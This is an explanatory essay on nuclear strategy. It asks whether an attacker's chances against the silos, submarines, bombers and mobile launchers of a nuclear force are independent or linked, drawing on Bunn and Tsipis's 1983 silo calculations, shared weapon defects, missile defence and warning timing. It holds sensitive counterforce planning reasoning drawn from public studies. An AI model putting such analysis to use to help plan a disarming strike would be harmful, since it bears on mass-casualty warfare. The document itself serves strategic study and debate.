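# Correlated or independent success against the legs of a nuclear force in a disarming first strike

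## What a disarming strike must achieve, and how the chances combine

A disarming first strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces that aims to leave the enemy unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage. It is a kind of counterforce strike, meaning one aimed at weapons rather than cities, and strategists call it a "splendid first strike" when it succeeds completely. No state has launched one against another's nuclear arsenal, but fear of one has shaped how the nuclear powers build and station their weapons. This is because deterrence between them rests on the second strike, the retaliation a state can still deliver after absorbing an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that mutual assured destruction results when both sides have an assured second strike and both know it. It quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought the balance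 was stable only as long as neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

The larger nuclear powers divide their weapons among separately based parts, called legs, to protect the second strike. The United States has three: land-based missiles in silos, missile submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on mobile launchers, heavy trucks that survive by moving and hiding. An attacker who wants to disarm such a state must succeed against every leg at nearly the same moment. The attacker will usually also want to cripple the command network, meaning the sensors, command posts and communications the victim would use to detect the attack and order a reply.

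The chance of disarming every leg depends on how hard each task is and on whether success against one leg makes success against the others more likely. If the tasks are independent, their chances multiply, so three tasks with a one-in-three chance each have a 1-in-27 chance of all succeeding. But a single condition might make all of them likely together, such as a lapse in the victim's readiness or a sensor that finds both trucks and submarines. The joint chance can then approach that of the hardest single task. Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could upset the nuclear balance. Arguments like this one depend on the lead being effective against several legs at once.

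### How each leg survives

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press list three strategies for making nuclear weapons survive an attack in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). A state can harden its weapons in reinforced silos and bunkers, conceal them by moving and hiding them, and rely on redundancy, keeping so many weapons of such different kinds that some will survive any attack. Bombers also need to take off before the enemy's missiles arrive.

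Missile silos are easy to find. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, count 400 American missiles spread over 450 silos, in three large fields that anyone can study on satellite images. Destroying silos was very difficult for most of the Cold War, because long-range missiles could not land close enough. Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. Those are chances per warhead, not the chance of defeating the whole leg, since even at 90 percent, one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 standing. An owner who sees the attack coming may also fire its silo missiles before the attack lands. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high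 alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

Submarines present the reverse problem. A nuclear explosion nearby would destroy a missile submarine, but the attacker has to know where it is. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained why finding one is hard in an interview with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. The search covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and almost every other kind of electromagnetic signal, so the attacker has to rely on sound. Only low-frequency sound carries far, and the water distorts it and is full of other noise. Modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. None of this protects a boat in port. The United States relies on submarines more than on its other legs, with roughly 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads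 on submarine missiles by the count of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues.

Mobile launchers on land also rely on concealment. Crews park them under netting, in tunnels or beneath bridges, and move them in short bursts, preferably at night or under cloud. An attacker who cannot find a launcher's exact position can still bombard the whole area where it might be, but that uses up warheads. Better surveillance reduces the number needed by shrinking the area. The United States has no mobile launchers, which Winter-Levy attributes to politics, since Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles on their highways. Russia depends on them heavily. *Current status*, a running count of Russian strategic forces, lists 198 missiles on mobile launchers and 112 in silos.

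Bombers on the ground are the easiest targets to destroy. They survive by scattering to many airfields and taking off on warning. Since 2019 American crews have practised moving between smaller fields, some of them in Canada, which gives an enemy more places to target. Kristensen and colleagues add that an enemy with enough long-range weapons could attack many of those fields at once. American bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, so in a crisis crews would have to load them before the bombers could be of use. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers at their bases, and Russia dispersed many of the others to three more airfields. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 60 Russian bombers remain, while *Current status* lists 47, so outside estimates differ even on the number of targets.

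What a disarming strike must achieve depends on the country attacked. Britain's nuclear force consists only of submarines, so an attacker has one task, though a very hard one. By Kristensen and Korda's estimate, China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. But it stores the great majority of its warheads separately from its missiles, so the storage sites are also targets and the timing of an attack matters a good deal.

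It is reasonable to start by assuming that success against each leg is independent, because the legs pose different physical problems for an attacker. A more accurate warhead helps greatly against a silo but doesn't help find a submarine, and a better sonar network can't detect a missile truck under a bridge. The designers of these forces intended these differences. Anyone who thinks an attacker could defeat the legs together has to identify a factor that affects more than one of them.

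### Why 95 percent is not enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a disarming strike must be nearly perfect to succeed. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises their view that even a first strike that is 95 percent effective leaves the stakes unchanged, because the remaining 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has about 620 warheads, and they report that the head of US Strategic Command credits Russia with 2,600 for its strategic forces. Five percent of those totals is 31 Chinese warheads and 130 Russian ones.

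One submarine can carry most of such a remainder. Winter-Levy says that a boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, but the average Russian boat has far fewer. *Current status* lists about 544 warheads for Russia's 13 missile submarines, or some 42 each, and a little under 1,700 for all Russian strategic forces. A strike that destroyed everything except one average Russian submarine would therefore eliminate more than 97 percent of the warheads but leave about 42 at sea, and the crew would have strong reason to use them.

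The attacker also has to strike every leg at once. Attacking them in turn would fail because the first explosions would warn the others. In the interview *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe the task as destroying hundreds of targets on land, at sea and in the air simultaneously, with no room for error. They add that nobody can rehearse it against the real targets.

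A "95 percent" success rate can mean two things. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have in mind a strike that destroys 95 percent of the weapons. A strike with a 95 percent chance of destroying all of them would be far more impressive, and a leader might conceivably gamble on it, though in the remaining one case in twenty anything from a single missile to almost the whole arsenal could survive. The average number of weapons destroyed can be the same in both cases, but the failures are distributed differently, depending on how strongly the weapons tend to survive or be destroyed together.

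Winter-Levy describes a rival school, damage limitation, that rejects the near-total standard. It has long had a place in American policy but has less support among academics. Its followers hold that losing two cities is enormously better than losing twenty, so the ability to destroy most of an arsenal is worth having even if some weapons get through. Choosing between the two standards is a political judgement about what a country would consider bearable. That judgement enters the arithmetic as one number, the count of surviving weapons an attacker is willing to face, which is zero under the strictest standard.

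Lieber and Press differ from Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly on how achievable the standard is. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they agree that from the mid-1960s the number of targets, the diversity of delivery systems and poor missile guidance virtually guaranteed that a disarming strike would fail. But when they modelled an American attack on Russia in 2006, using the same kind of calculation that had once demonstrated stalemate, they found that even Russia's arsenal could be destroyed. Better accuracy and smaller arsenals each explain part of the change. This result seriously challenges the view that a disarming strike would fail, but assessing it requires knowing which successes or failures the model treated as linked.

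### When the chances multiply

Let A stand for complete success against the silos, B for complete success against the submarines and C for the same against the bombers. If the three are independent, the product rule gives the chance of all three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

Three legs at 0.9 each give 0.729. Three at 0.3 give 0.027.

The rule is so convenient that people use it without noticing the condition attached to it. Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, in *Probabilistic Dependencies in Combat Models*, warned that analysts who multiply planning factors together are assuming an independence that may not be there. The version that always holds is the chain rule:

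P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second factor is the chance of destroying every submarine when the strike has also destroyed the silos. The joint chance is higher than the product of the separate chances if success against the silos makes success against the submarines more likely (positive dependence), and lower if it makes it less likely (negative dependence).

In practice an analyst may have a rough figure for the chance of success against each leg but no idea of the conditional chances. The separate figures still limit the joint chance. It cannot exceed the chance of success against the hardest leg, because total success requires success against that leg. It also cannot fall below one minus the sum of the chances of failure. Suppose the chance of success against each of three legs is 0.9, so the attack on each leg fails one time in ten. In the worst case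 for the attacker, the failures never coincide, so they spoil three attempts in ten and the joint chance is 0.7. If the failures always coincide, they spoil only one attempt in ten and the joint chance is 0.9. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

| Chance against each of three legs | Joint chance if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Highest divided by independent |
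|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.3 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 |

The last column matters most. When every leg is easy to destroy, dependence hardly matters, since the chance of destroying them all lies between 0.7 and 0.9 whatever the analyst assumes. When every leg is hard to destroy, the result depends almost entirely on whether the analyst assumes independence. Someone who multiplies three chances of 0.1 to get one in a thousand may be right or may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the per-leg figures aren't enough to tell which. Most people who think a disarming strike is infeasible believe that at least some legs are very hard to destroy, so they would most like to cite the reassuring product when it is least reliable.

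Real legs are not equally hard to destroy, and correlation matters less when one is much harder than the rest. Suppose the chances of success are 0.9 against silos, 0.6 against mobile launchers and 0.1 against submarines. The chance of destroying all three is 0.054 if the successes are independent and cannot exceed 0.1, the chance against submarines alone, so even perfect dependence would not quite double it. If only one leg is hard, the argument should be about that leg. Common causes matter much more when two or more legs are hard and the same cause would make them easy together.

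Negative dependence gets less attention. It can arise when effort that improves the attacker's odds against one leg worsens them against another. Warheads used to bombard the countryside where launchers may be hiding cannot also go to the silos. Aircraft and analysts assigned to one search are unavailable for another. An early move against submarines may alert the bomber crews. When each leg is hard to destroy, negative dependence can reduce the chance of destroying them all to zero.

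If attacks on individual targets succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying a whole leg is also the product of the chances against each target in it. To have a 0.9 chance of sinking all of eight submarines at sea, the attacker then needs nearly a 0.99 chance against each. For 200 silos, the figure is about 0.9995 each. At Lieber and Press's 90 percent per warhead, three warheads on every silo would give about a 0.82 chance of destroying all 200, and four would give 0.98, if the warheads fail independently. Dependence therefore matters both among the targets within a leg and between the legs.

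The chances of success should not all be multiplied together. Lalwani names three ways to take away a second strike: destroy the weapons, disable the command network so that no order gets through, or build missile defences good enough to stop the reply. If any one of these worked perfectly, it would be enough, so having several routes would raise the attacker's chance of success, whereas having to defeat every leg lowers it. More likely, none would work perfectly, and their effects would combine. Winter-Levy suggests, for instance, that a cyberattack on the command network might only delay a response, but that the delay could give the attacker time to find more submarines and launchers. The cyberattack would then act as something like a common cause, raising the attacker's odds against several legs at once.

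### A common cause, worked through

A small model illustrates the effect of a common cause. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the attacker has a capability that makes every leg vulnerable. The chance of success against each of three legs is 0.9 with the capability and 0.05 without it. Given whether the attacker has the capability, the outcomes against the three legs are independent.

An analyst who looks at one leg at a time gets

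0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

for each. Cubing that gives 0.011, about one in a hundred. The correct calculation multiplies inside each case first and averages afterwards:

0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.146

That is close to one in seven, and nearly fourteen times the cubed figure. The analyst made no error about any single leg, and the whole difference comes from averaging before cubing.

The chain rule shows where the extra chance comes from. The strike succeeds against the first leg with probability 0.22. Success there is strong evidence that the capability exists, and raises the probability that it does from 0.2 to 0.82. The chance of success against the second leg is then 0.75, and after a second success the chance against the third is 0.89. Multiplying 0.22 by 0.75 by 0.89 gives 0.146 again, allowing for rounding. The legs are linked only because the chance of success against each depends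 on whether the capability exists, which is unknown. Nothing that happens to the silos makes the submarines physically easier to find.

The probability of 0.146 applies to someone who does not know whether the capability exists. An attacker who knows that it exists has a chance of 0.9 cubed, or 0.729, and for that attacker successes against the legs are independent. An attacker who knows that it does not exist has a chance of about one in 8,000. Uncertainty about whether the capability exists and chance in the strike itself are both expressed as probabilities, but investigation can remove only the uncertainty about the capability.

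Suppose the attacker could run a peacetime trial against one leg that was exactly as hard as the real task, perhaps by tracking every enemy submarine for a month. Success would raise the estimated chance that the whole strike works from 0.146 to about 0.60, and failure would cut it to 0.02. No such trial exists. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker cannot practise against all the enemy's submarines, or try out malware on the actual command network, without seeming to begin the war. The attacker does accumulate partial evidence, however, and Winter-Levy also notes that a state's progress in using AI to sift intelligence it already collects could be almost invisible to its rivals. The attacker could then estimate its chance of success at about 0.73 while the intended victim, reasoning correctly from what it knows, still puts it at 0.15 or less.

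The model's assumption that the capability works equally well against every leg favors the attacker. If the capability instead gives a 0.9 chance of success against two legs and leaves the third at 0.05, the joint chance falls from 0.146 to 0.008. That is about three times the product of the per-leg chances, so the common cause still matters, but the strike is again very unlikely to succeed. Even an attacker who knew the capability was real would have only about a 0.04 chance of success. A claim that some technology could disarm a nuclear power therefore has to hold for every leg that counts, and a defender needs to keep only one of those legs out of the technology's reach.

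### Survivors and missile defence

So far positive dependence has helped the attacker, as it does whenever success requires destroying every target. Suppose ten targets each have a 0.9 chance of destruction. If they are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.35. If one fact decides the fate of all ten, it is 0.90. On average one target survives in both cases, but under independence most attacks leave one or two targets intact, while perfect dependence concentrates the failures in the one attack in ten that destroys nothing.

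The piled-up pattern is much better for an attacker who cannot tolerate a single survivor. Missile defence changes that by making a few survivors tolerable. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that even a well-executed first strike will probably miss something, and that the ability to stop what was missed makes the scheme viable. Suppose each surviving target is a single missile, and the defence is certain to stop a given number of them and no more.

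| Survivors the defence can absorb | Chance of success if targets are independent | Chance if they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Once the defence can handle two surviving missiles, correlation slightly hurts the attacker. The independent attack nearly always leaves few enough missiles for the defence to handle. The correlated attack still fails one time in ten, and the defence then faces ten missiles. Real defences are worst against a barrage like this. Lalwani judges that American defences would probably work against a single intercontinental missile, but that their hit rate would fall dramatically against a barrage, where decoys also cost the other side much less than interceptors cost the defender.

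Partial dependence can be worse for the attacker than either full dependence or full independence. Suppose the ten targets form two independent groups of five, and the targets within each group either all survive or are all destroyed. The attacker must now destroy both groups, because if either survived it could launch five missiles against a defence that can handle two. The chance of destroying both is 0.81. This pattern is arguably closer to a real arsenal than the other two, since weapons of the same type, based in the same way, are more likely to share weaknesses with each other than with another leg.

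The result for hard targets still holds. If each of the ten has only a 0.3 chance of destruction, and the attacker's defence can absorb two survivors, the attacker succeeds about once in 600 attempts when the outcomes are independent. If the ten stand or fall together, the chance of success is 0.3. On average seven targets survive, and only a rare run of good luck or a common cause would bring the number down to two. Independent failures are better for the attacker when the average number of survivors is within what the defence can absorb, but when the average is well above that, the attacker's main hope is that everything goes right together.

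These calculations treat the ten missiles as separate targets, which makes the defence look more effective than it would be, because some weapons survive or are destroyed together. Russia's newer missile submarines carry 16 missiles each, according to *Current status*. If the attacker misses one submarine, all 16 of its missiles survive, and a defence designed to intercept two missiles would face 16.

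## An attack on American missile silos, as calculated in 1983

Missiles in silos miles apart can survive together, like missiles aboard the same submarine, if the warheads sent to destroy them share an error. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) calculated how such errors would affect a Soviet attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system in 1977, and simple calculations suggested that the Soviets could soon destroy most of the Minuteman force on the ground. American strategists called this the "window of vulnerability" and used it to justify new missiles, including the MX and the Trident II. Bunn and Tsipis objected that the calculations described a nearly flawless attack.

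### From 86 percent to 45 percent

A Minuteman silo could withstand a blast pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch. The half-megaton warheads on the best Soviet missiles produced that pressure out to roughly 300 metres, so a warhead had to explode within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it. Engineers express a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half its warheads would fall. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for one warhead:

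chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

The Soviet SS-19 missile had an estimated CEP of 250 metres. The lethal radius is 1.2 times that, so the formula gives one warhead a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo. If two warheads succeed or fail independently, their combined chance is 1 − 0.37², or 86 percent, and 2,000 warheads would destroy about 860 of the 1,000 missiles. Such figures circulated widely in the American debate.

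If every Soviet missile worked, each warhead would have a 63 percent chance of destroying its target silo. Bunn and Tsipis thought a reliability of 75 percent more plausible, which lowers the chance to 0.75 × 0.63, or 47 percent, for one warhead and to 72 percent for two aimed at the same silo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were citing a reliability of 70 to 75 percent at the time. Bunn and Tsipis then asked what would happen if one factor at a time turned out worse than the Soviet planner expected.

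| What turns out worse than expected | By how much | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 72% |
| Accuracy | CEP 10% larger | 66% |
| Reliability | 10% lower | 67% |
| Explosive yield | 25% lower | 66% |
| Silo hardness | 20% higher | 68% |
| Interference between warheads | Second wave loses 5% of its warheads, and its re-entry errors double | 65% |
| All of these together | | 45% |

They considered these variations modest. The United States flew only 25 to 30 tests of a new missile when it entered service, and five to ten a year afterwards. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so even American estimates of the hardness of American silos rested on theory and scale models. Designers could also misjudge a warhead's yield. A new Minuteman warhead fell well short of its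 predicted yield in each of its first three tests.

Bunn and Tsipis conceded that it was unlikely that everything would go badly wrong at once. But interference plus any two of the other variations would bring the share of the force destroyed below 55 percent. They concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the force, and that quoting the figure to two digits was "grotesquely misleading".

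Chance differences between individual silos could not lower the result from 72 percent to 45. If each of 1,000 silos independently has a 0.72 chance of being destroyed, the number destroyed will be between about 690 and 750 about 95 percent of the time, and a result of 450 is practically impossible. The lower figure is possible because the variations apply to the whole force. If the planner assumed a CEP of 250 metres and the true value is 275, the error affects every missile.

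### One error, one trial

A CEP describes random scatter around an average point of impact. Bunn and Tsipis pointed out that this point may lie some distance from the target, which they called the bias. The usual calculation assumes that the bias is zero. If a planner's map places one silo 20 metres too far south, it has probably shifted the neighbouring silos too. A missile's instruments cannot sense gravity directly, so its computer uses a mathematical model of the earth's gravity field, and missiles launched from neighbouring silos will share the model's errors. Warheads that come down over the same missile field also pass through the same winds.

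A bias below about 100 metres makes little difference, because the lethal radius is three times as large. A bias of about 280 metres would cut the 72 percent to 50 percent and the 45 percent to 31 percent.

An attacker can't count on a large number of warheads to average out a bias that they share. If an error varies randomly between warheads, 2,000 warheads give 2,000 independent trials, and the result will be close to the average. If part of the force shares the error completely, then "for that fraction the attack provides only a single trial". Bunn and Tsipis compared this to rolling two dice, where the average of many rolls is predictable but a twelve on a single roll would not be astonishing.

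Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker sends one warhead at each of the 150 silos in a field, and that each warhead has a one-in-ten chance of an error large enough to make it miss. If the errors are independent, about 15 warheads miss. If all the warheads share a single error, there is a one-in-ten chance that all 150 miss and a nine-in-ten chance that none does. Sending a second warhead at each silo would reduce the number of silos that escape to one or two if the errors were independent. It would not help if the error were shared, because the second warhead would miss by the same distance in the same direction as the first.

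It is harder to say how large these errors were. Bunn and Tsipis accepted that peacetime testing could remove the most significant biases in the guidance system. Errors from gravity were more difficult to remove, because a test along one route reveals little about the gravity field along another. No test could reproduce the weather over an enemy's missile field. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that bias made the predicted accuracies impossible to achieve with any certainty. That claim is stronger than the calculation supports. Bias makes the result of an attack uncertain, but the bias could be small and the attack could go as planned.

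The same dependence appears in other kinds of combat. Davis, whose warning about multiplying planning factors applies here, uses the example of ships crossing a minefield. The mines stay in place from one ship to the next, so the ships' chances of crossing safely are linked. The possible losses then tend to cluster around several values, and the average may not be close to any of them. Davis thinks such dependencies occur in virtually every part of combat modelling and complains that analysts too often report the expected result without examining the spread.

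### Shared rockets and crowded skies

Davis also describes two ways in which the warheads aimed at a silo depend on one another. The simple formula for the chance that *n* warheads destroy it is

D = 1 − (1 − R × P)ⁿ

where R is the reliability of a warhead and P its chance of destroying the silo if it works. This treats every warhead as independent. In fact the rocket was the part most likely to fail, and the SS-19 carried six warheads and another Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten. When a rocket failed, all its warheads failed with it.

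Planners responded with cross-targeting, which means aiming warheads from different missiles at each silo. Davis uses a reliability of 0.85 and a kill chance of 0.65. If both warheads are on one rocket, and only the rocket is unreliable, the chance of destroying the silo is 0.85 × (1 − 0.35²), or about 0.75. If they are on different rockets, the chance is 0.80. In an attack on 1,000 silos, about 50 fewer would survive. Cross-targeting works because rockets usually fail one at a time, but it gives no protection against a fault in every rocket of the type.

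The other dependence is negative, because a nuclear explosion can destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive, an effect strategists call fratricide. If two warheads arrive at the same moment, radiation from the first to explode will disable the other. If the second arrives a few seconds later, it meets a fireball, winds of several hundred kilometres an hour and debris from the crater. It is travelling at about six kilometres a second, so a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. The larger particles can take 20 minutes to fall, and the dust stays in the air longer.

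With Davis's figures, about 200 of 1,000 silos survive if the two warheads are independent. If the second warhead never gets through, about 450 survive, which agrees with Davis's statement that strong interference more than doubles the number of surviving missiles. Bunn and Tsipis assumed a milder effect, but they noticed that avoiding interference creates another problem. If the attacker waits ten minutes for the debris to settle, any missile whose first assigned warhead failed to arrive is undamaged and can be launched in the meantime. A missile climbing slowly out of its silo can pass through dust that would wreck an incoming warhead. If a quarter of the Minuteman force escaped this way, the share destroyed would fall to 56 percent even if everything else went to plan. The attacker might keep the missiles in their silos by exploding more warheads overhead at intervals, but this would use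 up more weapons.

A third wave of warheads would not have helped much either. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that it would have raised the pessimistic figure from 45 percent to 57, so the Soviet Union would have used 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 American ones.

### What better accuracy has changed

Bunn and Tsipis did not expect their reassuring result to last. They noted that missile accuracy had been doubling about every seven years, and calculated that a Soviet force twice as accurate would destroy more than 80 percent of the silos, even after some interference and unfavourable variations. Under the formula, halving the CEP from 250 metres to 125 raises the chance that a working warhead destroys its silo from 63 percent to 98. A CEP 10 percent worse than expected then lowers that chance by only two percentage points.

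American weapons have made this improvement. Lieber and Press calculated that a submarine warhead's chance of destroying a silo rose from 9 to 90 percent, and Snyder finds that American ballistic missiles now typically have a chance well above 90 percent. More surprisingly, American conventional cruise missiles can do about as well, according to Snyder.

Accuracy also reduces the interference problem. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, summarises Lieber and Press's reasoning that modern warheads may fail in flight, but those that arrive do not miss. A second warhead is therefore needed only at silos where the first did not explode, and there the air is still clear. Explosions at neighbouring silos complicate this. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that the clouds over a Minuteman field, where silos stand about eight kilometres apart, would merge within ten minutes. After one minute, however,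 each cloud would extend only about 2.5 kilometres from its centre, so a second warhead following closely might avoid most of the dust.

The link between an attack on the bombers and an attack on the silos has also weakened since 1983. Some American bombers could then take off within 15 minutes, and only missiles from nearby submarines could reach their airfields in time. Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so that task fell to land-based missiles, which took about half an hour to arrive. Explosions at the airfields would therefore have given more than 15 minutes' warning of the attack on the silos. Success against the bombers made success against the silos less likely, and Bunn and Tsipis thought it impossible to destroy both. They foresaw that accurate submarine missiles would weaken this protection because they could strike both targets at the same time.

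It is less clear that Russian weapons have overtaken the 1983 figures. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT simulated a Russian attack on the 400 American silo missiles. One warhead for each silo left 205 missiles, give or take 9. Each warhead therefore had about a 49 percent chance of destroying its target, lower than the 63 percent that Bunn and Tsipis started from. An attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile left 102. Montoya and Kemp deliberately favoured Russia by assuming no failures and no interference. *ICBM vulnerability*, an article in the *American Journal of Physics*, had predicted that American silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. The difference may be partly because the early estimates were too high, since Snyder notes that American analysts of the 1970s had exaggerated what Soviet missiles could do.

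The margin of 9 in Montoya and Kemp's result is about what 400 independent trials would produce, and it covers chance variation among individual warheads. If Russian missiles are more or less accurate than Montoya and Kemp assumed, the difference applies to the whole force, and the number of survivors could change by far more than 9. This part of the 1983 argument doesn't depend on how accurate missiles are.

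Greater accuracy may even make the outcomes more correlated. Widely scattered warheads with a large bias will still hit some silos by chance, whereas tightly grouped ones will nearly all hit or nearly all miss. A nuclear warhead has a large lethal radius, so it can miss by much more than a conventional weapon and still destroy a silo. Lieber and Press point out that jamming or bad weather can degrade accuracy in wartime. A jammer that shifted every cruise missile by the same few dozen metres might save a whole field of silos from a conventional attack.

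### One weapon against several legs

Silos are only some of the fixed targets in a disarming strike. Montoya and Kemp sketch an American retaliatory plan that assigns 300 silo-based missiles, all of the same type, to 126 Russian silos, seven bases for mobile launchers, three bomber bases and two submarine bases. If that type had a serious hidden defect, weapons in every Russian leg would survive for the same reason.

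Such a defect occurred in the W47, the warhead on the American Polaris submarine missile, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987). A pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 had prevented the designers from making the explosive core itself safe against accidents, so they added a mechanical safety device, which corroded. When inspectors sampled the warheads, they found that many could not finish arming. A large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and that fraction was growing as the warheads aged. The laboratory replaced the core of the warhead.

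The corrosion left some W47s working, but it lowered the reliability of the whole type by more than any planner had allowed for. The reliability row of Bunn and Tsipis's table covers the same kind of error on a much smaller scale. If a similar fault had made half the Soviet warheads in their example duds, the share of silos destroyed would have fallen from 72 percent to about 42 percent.

Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American warheads, and were arguing for continued nuclear testing, so they had reason to stress what could go wrong. Even so, they listed many problems. A third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems. The warhead for the air-launched cruise missile was ready for deployment when its first stage produced only a small fraction of the expected yield in a low-temperature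 test.

*Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation* (Darby 2011), a Sandia National Laboratories report, shows that an average failure rate can conceal the risk of many weapons failing together. Among 1,000 weapons that each have a 0.1 chance of failure, the chance that 130 or more fail is about 0.001 if they fail independently and 0.1 if they share one cause. When the required reliability is 90 percent, Darby proposes looking more closely at a shared flaw if it affects more than 10 percent of the weapons.

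In one of Darby's examples, 200 of the 1,000 weapons share a flaw that has a 0.1 chance of disabling them all, and each weapon also has a 0.05 chance of failing by itself. About 7 percent fail on average, which is within a limit of 10 percent, but there is a one in ten chance of losing 200 or more. A reliability figure alone does not show this risk. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines the American instruction for testing nuclear weapon systems, which defines reliability as the probability that a warhead detonates at its aim point in the absence of enemy action, and argues that the official methods may give commanders false confidence. Darby also notes, more reassuringly for planners, that a shared fault can be easier to find in a sample than an independent one, as the W47's was.

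Using one type of weapon against every leg has an advantage as well as a drawback for an attacker who must destroy them all. Suppose each weapon type has a 5 percent chance of a disabling defect, and a type without one always succeeds. An attacker who uses one type against silos, ports and airfields has a 0.95 chance of destroying all three. With a different type for each, and independent defects, the chance falls to 0.95³, or about 0.86. But the attacker with one type also has a 5 percent chance of destroying nothing, and adding more warheads of that type cannot reduce it. The attacker could extend cross-targeting by aiming weapons of two different types, not just from two different rockets, at every target. If the two types' defects are independent, the attack then fails only when both are defective, about one time in 400.

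Two designs may still share parts. Verdon (2019), who ran defense programs at the agency responsible for American warheads, told Congress that problems with electrical components would delay both the B61-12, a bomb carried by aircraft, and an upgrade of the W88, a submarine warhead. Reif (2019), in *U.S. Bomb Programs Face Delays, Cost Hikes*, reports that commercially available capacitors intended for both weapons had failed to meet reliability requirements, and that the delay would last about 20 months and cost as much as $850 million. According to Seapower, a review panel advised the agency to replace the parts rather than risk failures later. Stress tests revealed the fault before production. Otherwise, a planner who combined the two weapons to spread the risk would have relied on the same doubtful capacitors in both.

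A weapon defect of this kind correlates the results of attacks only on forces at known locations: silos, submarines in port, launchers in their garrisons and bombers on their airfields. The attacker must still find submarines at sea, and in 1983 Bunn and Tsipis expected the thousands of American warheads on them to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

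## A surprise strike on Russia: warning and alert status as links between the legs

Timing also links the attacks on silos, airfields and ports, and in 1983 that link made the attacker's task harder. The standard account comes from the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually called the Scowcroft Commission. President Reagan had asked it how to base US land-based missiles, after a decade of argument about whether any new missile in a silo could survive. The Commission answered, in part, that people had been judging the silos in isolation, and that bombers and silo missiles were "more survivable together" than either would be alone.

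### How the bombers protected the silos

The argument rests on a mismatch that Bunn and Tsipis also described, between Soviet submarine missiles, which were fast but inaccurate, and land-based ones, which were slower but could destroy silos. A planner could launch both at the same time or time them to arrive together, but either way one of the legs under attack would survive.

If the planner launches the submarine and land-based missiles at the same time, the submarine missiles hit the bomber bases first, and the president then has more than a quarter of an hour to fire the silo missiles before they are hit. The Commission called this a "launch after attack", as distinct from launch on warning, in which leaders act on sensor readings alone. If the planner instead delays the submarine missiles so that all the warheads explode together, the United States detects the land-based launches at the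 start and orders its bombers into the air, and most of the alert bombers have taken off by the time the warheads arrive.

Let A again stand for success against the silos and C for success against the bombers. Suppose that an attack on either leg alone, timed to suit that leg, has a 0.8 chance of success. An analyst who assumes independence gets 0.64 for the pair. The chain rule gives much lower figures, here with invented conditional chances:

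Launch together: P(C) × P(A given C) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

Arrive together: P(A) × P(C given A) = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The planner can pick the better of these but cannot get near 0.64, because the two figures of 0.8 belong to different attacks.

The 0.2 depends on a guess about what the president would do. The Commission said only that the Soviets "should have no confidence" that the United States would hold back, not that the president would fire. A planner who expected the president to hesitate for 20 minutes might put P(A given C) at 0.6, which would make the joint chance 0.48.

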